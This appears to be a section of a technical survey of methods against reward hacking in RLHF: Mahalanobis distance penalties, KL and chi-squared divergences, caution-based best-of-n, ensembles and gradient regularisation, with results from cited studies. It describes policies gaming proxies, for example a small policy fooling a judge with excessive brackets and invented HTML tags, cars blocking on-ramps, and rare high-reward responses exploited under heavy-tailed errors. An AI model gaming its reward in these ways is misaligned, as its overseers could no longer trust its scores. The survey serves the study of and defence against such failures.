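Correcting a known bias directly can cause other faults. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a reward model's score minus a length penalty. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. When trained without the penalty, the model kept its original confidence and accuracy.

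Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that transfers the bias to another feature, because the transfer appears only in the responses that the optimised policy produces. They recommend examining those responses for several biases at once. The same advice applies to a distance penalty, since a reward model that does well on old responses may still reward the wrong things in new responses that incur little penalty.

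### When the best candidates are outliers

A tighter guard also rejects more good candidates. In *Design-Bench*, a collection of test problems for offline optimisation, Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) note that the best drug molecules and robot shapes typically lie in the tail of the recorded data. A designer who stays very close to the data may never find them. They call the conflict between reaching such designs and avoiding errors far from the data one of the core challenges in the field.

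An excellent design can be an outlier even if every part of it is familiar. Trabucco and colleagues consider a design whose quality is the sum of contributions from separate parts. The data may include the best version of each part but no design that combines them all. Suppose there are 20 independent parts, and the best version of each is 1.64 standard deviations above average, a level that one design in 20 exceeds. The combination has a d² of 54, above the 99% threshold of 38. A Mahalanobis limit set at that threshold would reject it, although a model that had learned each part's contribution could predict its quality accurately.

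Large errors far from the data are not always harmful. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained five kinds of model on design problems, with eight runs of each. They measured each model's errors on high-scoring designs outside the training data, then ran an optimiser on the model and recorded the quality of the best design it found. Smaller errors did not reliably lead to better designs. The rank correlation between error and design quality was 0.23 for a robot-shape problem and −0.24 for a DNA problem.

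The models' ability to pick out the best of the unfamiliar designs was a better guide, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.52. A model can overestimate every distant design and still rank them correctly. A distance penalty would then change a correct ranking and could make the result worse.

The same trade-off applies to language models, since reinforcement learning is meant to produce better responses than the SFT model usually does. If the SFT model rarely checks its arithmetic, a response that checks it carefully may be an outlier. The IBL experiments are somewhat reassuring, because adding the penalty improved the win rate in all 16 comparisons. But they measured average preference over many prompts, so they could have missed the loss of a few exceptional answers.

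### Refitting the reference distribution

Updating the reference distribution as the policy improves can reduce this problem. If the policy learns to check its arithmetic, a penalty based on SFT responses will count against that habit for the rest of training. Refitting the mean and covariance to the policy's recent responses would make the habit typical of the reference distribution.

Refitting also relaxes the guard. In the 128-feature example, a policy can shift its responses by 6 standard deviations in one direction while a typical response stays below the threshold. If the developer then refits to the new responses alone, the limit in that direction rises from 6.4 to 12.4. Refitting to an equal mixture of old and new responses raises the limit further, to about 23, because the mixture has a mean of 3 and a variance of 10 in that direction.

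With repeated refitting, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can go. Responses that exploit any flaw the policy has already found also become part of the reference. If the responses have become more alike, refitting to them alone makes the penalty stricter in some directions, because the smaller variances increase the distance assigned to ordinary variation.

Refitting the reference provides no new evidence about whether the reward model is accurate, whereas the new comparisons that Wolf and colleagues collected do. The best time to move the reference is after retraining the reward model on such comparisons, with the compared responses as the reference sample. Dai and colleagues likewise argue that a region around the starting policy does not match the region where the reward model is reliable, and they define their region from the reward model's training data.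 In design problems, the equivalent is to measure some of the new designs before treating them as ordinary.

The representation used to measure distance can change during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that the same response to the same prompt produced significantly different activations in a policy at different stages of training. A distance based on the policy's activations would therefore need refitting even if the policy's responses stayed the same. IBL avoids this problem because it uses the reward model's representation, which is fixed during reinforcement learning.

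A developer who refits the reference could also keep the original, with a looser limit, so that many small steps cannot add up to an unlimited shift. No published experiment seems to have refitted the reference for a Mahalanobis penalty during training, so there is little guidance on how often to refit or how loose the second limit should be.

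## How the penalty compares with other ways of staying near the data

A Mahalanobis penalty depends on where a response's features lie, while a KL penalty depends on how probable the response is under two models. One simple case links them exactly. Suppose the SFT responses have Gaussian features, and optimisation shifts their mean without changing the covariance. If d is the Mahalanobis distance between the old and new means, then:

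- KL divergence = d²/2
- chi-squared divergence = exp(d²) − 1

The chi-squared divergence is the average of p/q − 1 over the policy's responses, where p and q are a response's probabilities under the policy and the SFT model. As d rises from 2 to 3, the KL divergence rises from 2 to 4.5, and the chi-squared divergence rises from about 54 to about 8,100.

Real policies change in other ways too, and the measures then give conflicting results. The table is for 128 independent Gaussian features, on the assumption that nothing else about the responses changes. Its last column is the average squared distance of single responses, which starts at 128.

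| Change in the policy | KL | Chi-squared | Average d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean shifts by 2 | 2 | 54 | 132 |
| Always picks one of 16 equally likely wordings with the same features | 2.8 | 15 | 128 |
| Every variance halves | 12 | 100 million | 64 |
| Every variance doubles | 20 | infinite | 256 |
| Gives a one-in-a-billion response, at distance 40, 1% of the time | 0.15 | 100,000 | 143 |

The second row illustrates the usual complaint that KL penalties penalise the policy for harmless changes in wording. The third shows a weakness of the Mahalanobis penalty, which is lower when the policy makes its responses more alike. In the last row, the KL penalty hardly rises for a response that the SFT model would almost never give, because it uses only the logarithm of the change in probability.

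Developers do not always use a KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large-scale training recipes from 2025 that omit it and still improve reasoning. The paper calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, since limiting how far the policy moves does not correct the proxy reward.

### Chi-squared divergence and visited states

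In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for a chi-squared penalty. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that a base policy, such as the SFT model, produces. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But when the self-driving cars were optimised for average speed, they blocked the on-ramps. This raised the average by letting motorway traffic move freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

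Let r be the correlation, and let P and G be the policy's gains over the base policy in proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that:

G ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The bound holds only if the policy never does anything that has zero probability under the base policy. Maximising the bound's right-hand side amounts to maximising the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², and the multiple is larger when the correlation is weaker.

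The Gaussian case shows how conservative the bound is. If the mean shifts by d in the direction of a linear proxy, then P = d. With a correlation of 0.9, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.48 at a shift of 1. It falls to zero at a shift of about 1.65, and at 2 it permits a loss of 1.3.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the exact worst case over all true rewards with the required correlation:

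worst-case G = r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

This raises the guaranteed gain at a shift of 1 to 0.53, but the gain still reaches zero at the same point as under the earlier bound. The worst case is so bad because the true reward may be very low on exactly the responses that the base policy hardly ever gives.

Liu and colleagues also consider rewards that are linear in known features, and whiten the features to solve the problem. If both rewards are linear and their weights can have either sign (Liu and colleagues require non-negative weights), d² replaces χ² in the formula, where d is the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's average features and the base policy's. For a shift of 2 along the proxy's direction, the second term is zero and the guaranteed gain is 1.8. The choice between the two penalties therefore depends partly on how irregular the reward model's errors might be. The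 Mahalanobis penalty is enough if the rewards are linear. The chi-squared penalty covers any error consistent with the correlation, but it stops optimisation much sooner.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing the states that policies reach, not just their actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They proved that almost none of the penalties that use only action probabilities can guarantee a bound like theirs in general. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot answering a single prompt, but they can differ in long conversations or when the model uses tools.

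The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. For each penalty, the team reported the weight that gave the best result.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
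| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Including states in the penalty made a large difference in the glucose and gridworld experiments. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker, especially for the chatbot, where the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27). Staying near the base policy gave up most of the possible improvement in the pandemic simulation, where even chi-squared on states and actions captured only about a ninth of the improvement from training on the true reward.

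Choosing each weight by its true reward also makes the results look better than they would in practice, because a developer with a real proxy cannot choose weights this way. Liu and colleagues instead chose r by its worst-case return, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value.

Estimating the divergence over states requires a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and this training must continue as the policy changes. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw's team had updated the discriminator too few times, so the policy still visited states that the base policy never reached. Training the discriminator more thoroughly reduced these visits and improved worst-case performance. A Mahalanobis penalty avoids this difficulty because it never estimates the policy's distribution.

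### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) proved that some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at almost no KL divergence, with no improvement in true reward.

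The proof uses a policy that makes a few extreme responses more likely. Suppose the chance that an SFT response scores above t is 1/t³, so a score above 10,000 has a chance of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this chance to one in 2,000 gains at least 5 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats. At higher values of t, the same gain requires even less divergence. If the chance of scoring above t were exp(−t) instead, raising the chance of a score above 10,000 to one in 2,000 would require about 5 nats.

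A distance penalty does not automatically avoid this problem. The extra reward and the extra penalty are both proportional to how often the policy gives the extreme response, so that frequency cancels out when the two are compared. Giving the extreme response more often improves the policy's overall score whenever that response's reward minus its penalty is higher than an ordinary response's.

For a linear reward with a standard deviation of 1, a score 10,000 points above the mean requires a Mahalanobis distance of at least 10,000. A squared penalty with a weight of 1 would then subtract at least 100 million points, removing any incentive to seek that score. An unsquared penalty at IBL's weight of 0.1 might subtract only 1,000 points, leaving the policy with a net gain of 9,000.

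With a nonlinear reward such as InfoRM's, a response could have an enormous score at an ordinary distance, and neither penalty would help.

A chi-squared penalty does better in the example, where the chi-squared divergence is about 250,000. In general, the gain in average reward cannot exceed √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the SFT model. This protection requires a finite standard deviation. If the probability of a reward above t fell only as 1/t^1.5, the standard deviation would be infinite and the same construction would drive the chi-squared divergence to zero as well.

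Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in practice. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two reward models, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with one of the two, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores for the Llama responses looked approximately normal. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points, while its KL divergence would increase by more than 13 nats. A stronger search might still find worse cases.

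Light-tailed error is not enough to prevent over-optimisation either. Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the KL penalty lets the true reward grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself light-tailed with no upper bound. Gao and colleagues' gold scores nevertheless fell, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true reward but varies only among mediocre responses. Selecting for an extremely high proxy score then picks mediocre responses with large errors, and the expected true reward returns to its starting value.

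### Penalising prediction error

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity with a neural network instead of a covariance matrix. Their method, called caution, is designed for best-of-n selection:

1. Take the activations from an early layer of the reward model as a target.
2. Train a smaller network to predict them, using the language model's ordinary responses.
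3. For each new response, subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward.

Another way to stay near the data is to penalise responses on which a trained predictor does badly. The predictor should be accurate on responses like those it trained on and inaccurate on unusual ones. This reverses a technique for exploration in reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for reaching states where such a predictor does badly.

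The team trained the predictor on up to 5,000 responses to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They then tested it on other GSM8K questions, on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 responses to each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the number of responses that gave the highest accuracy, then at 512.

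| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Lowest prediction error | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Caution nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward worked better than combining it with the penalty, so much of the benefit came from avoiding a bad reward model. Part of the benefit also seems to come from formatting. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required answer format, and caution moved it down to 996th. A simple format check would be a useful baseline.

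When the predictor learned the outputs of a randomly initialised network instead of reward-model features, the best accuracy at 512 responses fell from 81.0% to 74.9% in the same test. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of the simpler ones but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well.

In the linear version of Yu and colleagues' theory, the training responses occupy only some of the directions in feature space, and caution's prediction error is roughly the squared length of a response's component in the remaining directions. Unlike a Mahalanobis penalty, caution here does not penalise moving far along a direction present in the training data, and neither does the principal-component penalty from the design experiments.

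The theory also assumes that the reward model is wrong only in directions missing from the training data. In the experiments, the predictor trained on responses from the same language model that supplied the candidates, so there was no clean division between directions the training data covered and directions it missed. If those responses varied in every direction, a perfectly trained linear predictor would have no error anywhere, so the method relies on the predictor having errors that the penalty can guard against.

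Yu and colleagues compared caution with chi-squared regularised sampling, two other modified forms of best-of-n, and the version with a random target. They did not test a Mahalanobis distance or any other density estimate. The earlier calculations showed that a Mahalanobis filter would hardly affect best-of-n selection when rewards are linear and there are many Gaussian features. It is unclear whether real responses behave like that, but caution's results suggest that at least some high-scoring responses are visibly unusual.

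### Reward-model ensembles

Ensembles of reward models are an older proposal. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that a policy could still exploit errors the models shared.

Later comparisons have been unfavourable to ensembles. In Liu and colleagues' chatbot experiment, an ensemble improved only slightly on the base policy's true reward and had a lower worst-case return than their own method. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compared InfoRM with all three kinds of ensemble. With Llama2-7B, the strongest ensemble was the one that uses its members' lowest score. InfoRM led it by 26 points on Anthropic-Helpful and 33 on Anthropic-Harmless, and adding IBL raised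 these leads only to 29 and 36.

### Changing where training settles

Gradient regularisation penalises the squared gradient of the average reward with respect to the policy's weights, rather than distance from the data (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ICML 2026). This steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the policy barely affect its reward.

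The argument is that a sharp peak in the proxy often indicates an error. If two nearly identical responses get very different scores, and true quality changes gradually, at least one of the scores must be wrong. The proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, and a language model has neither. In a summarisation experiment, though, the reward model's errors on the policy's current responses fell as the gradient shrank.

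The table shows results from two tests with Qwen2.5 models. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers, and the GSM8K figures are the percentage of correct answers after training with a small language model as the judge.

| Penalty | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
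| Gradient | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The team tuned the strength of each penalty for each model size on AlpacaFarm, which makes the comparison with KL fairer than one using a single weight. The extra computation was small. In one run, it lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

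Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method may favour maxima that are flat but wrong. For instance, a reward model that consistently prefers confident answers might create such a maximum.

They also tested a KL penalty whose reference periodically moves to the current policy. On summarisation, this raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed KL weight matched it. The gain required no new comparisons, because the reward model stayed the same. This gives some reason to refit the reference of a Mahalanobis penalty during training. However, they attribute the gain to the long stretches of training between resets, which let the policy settle on flatter maxima, and refitting a Mahalanobis penalty might not have that effect.

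### Direct comparisons with the Mahalanobis penalty

The table covers language-model training and response selection.

| Method | What it measures | Main extra cost | Tested against a Mahalanobis penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Change in response probabilities | Running the SFT model on each response | Yes, with the same reward model |
| Chi-squared penalty | The same change, with large ratios weighted far more | The same, or a discriminator if it covers visited states | No |
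| Caution | Error in predicting reward-model features | Training a predictor and running it on each response | No |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between reward models | Training and running several reward models | Only with a different reward model on each side |
| Gradient regularisation | Sensitivity of the reward to the policy's weights | A second gradient calculation per update | No |

The KL comparison is the only one that isolates the penalty's effect, although the team used one hand-picked KL weight for both ordinary and harmful requests. Shi and colleagues' comparison with isolation forests and other boundaries covers only design problems.

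Of the missing comparisons, the one between caution and a Mahalanobis penalty would be the easiest to run, because both can use the same reward-model activations and best-of-n selection requires no reinforcement learning. A researcher could fit a mean and covariance to the responses used to train the predictor, then rescore the same 512 candidates per question with each penalty.
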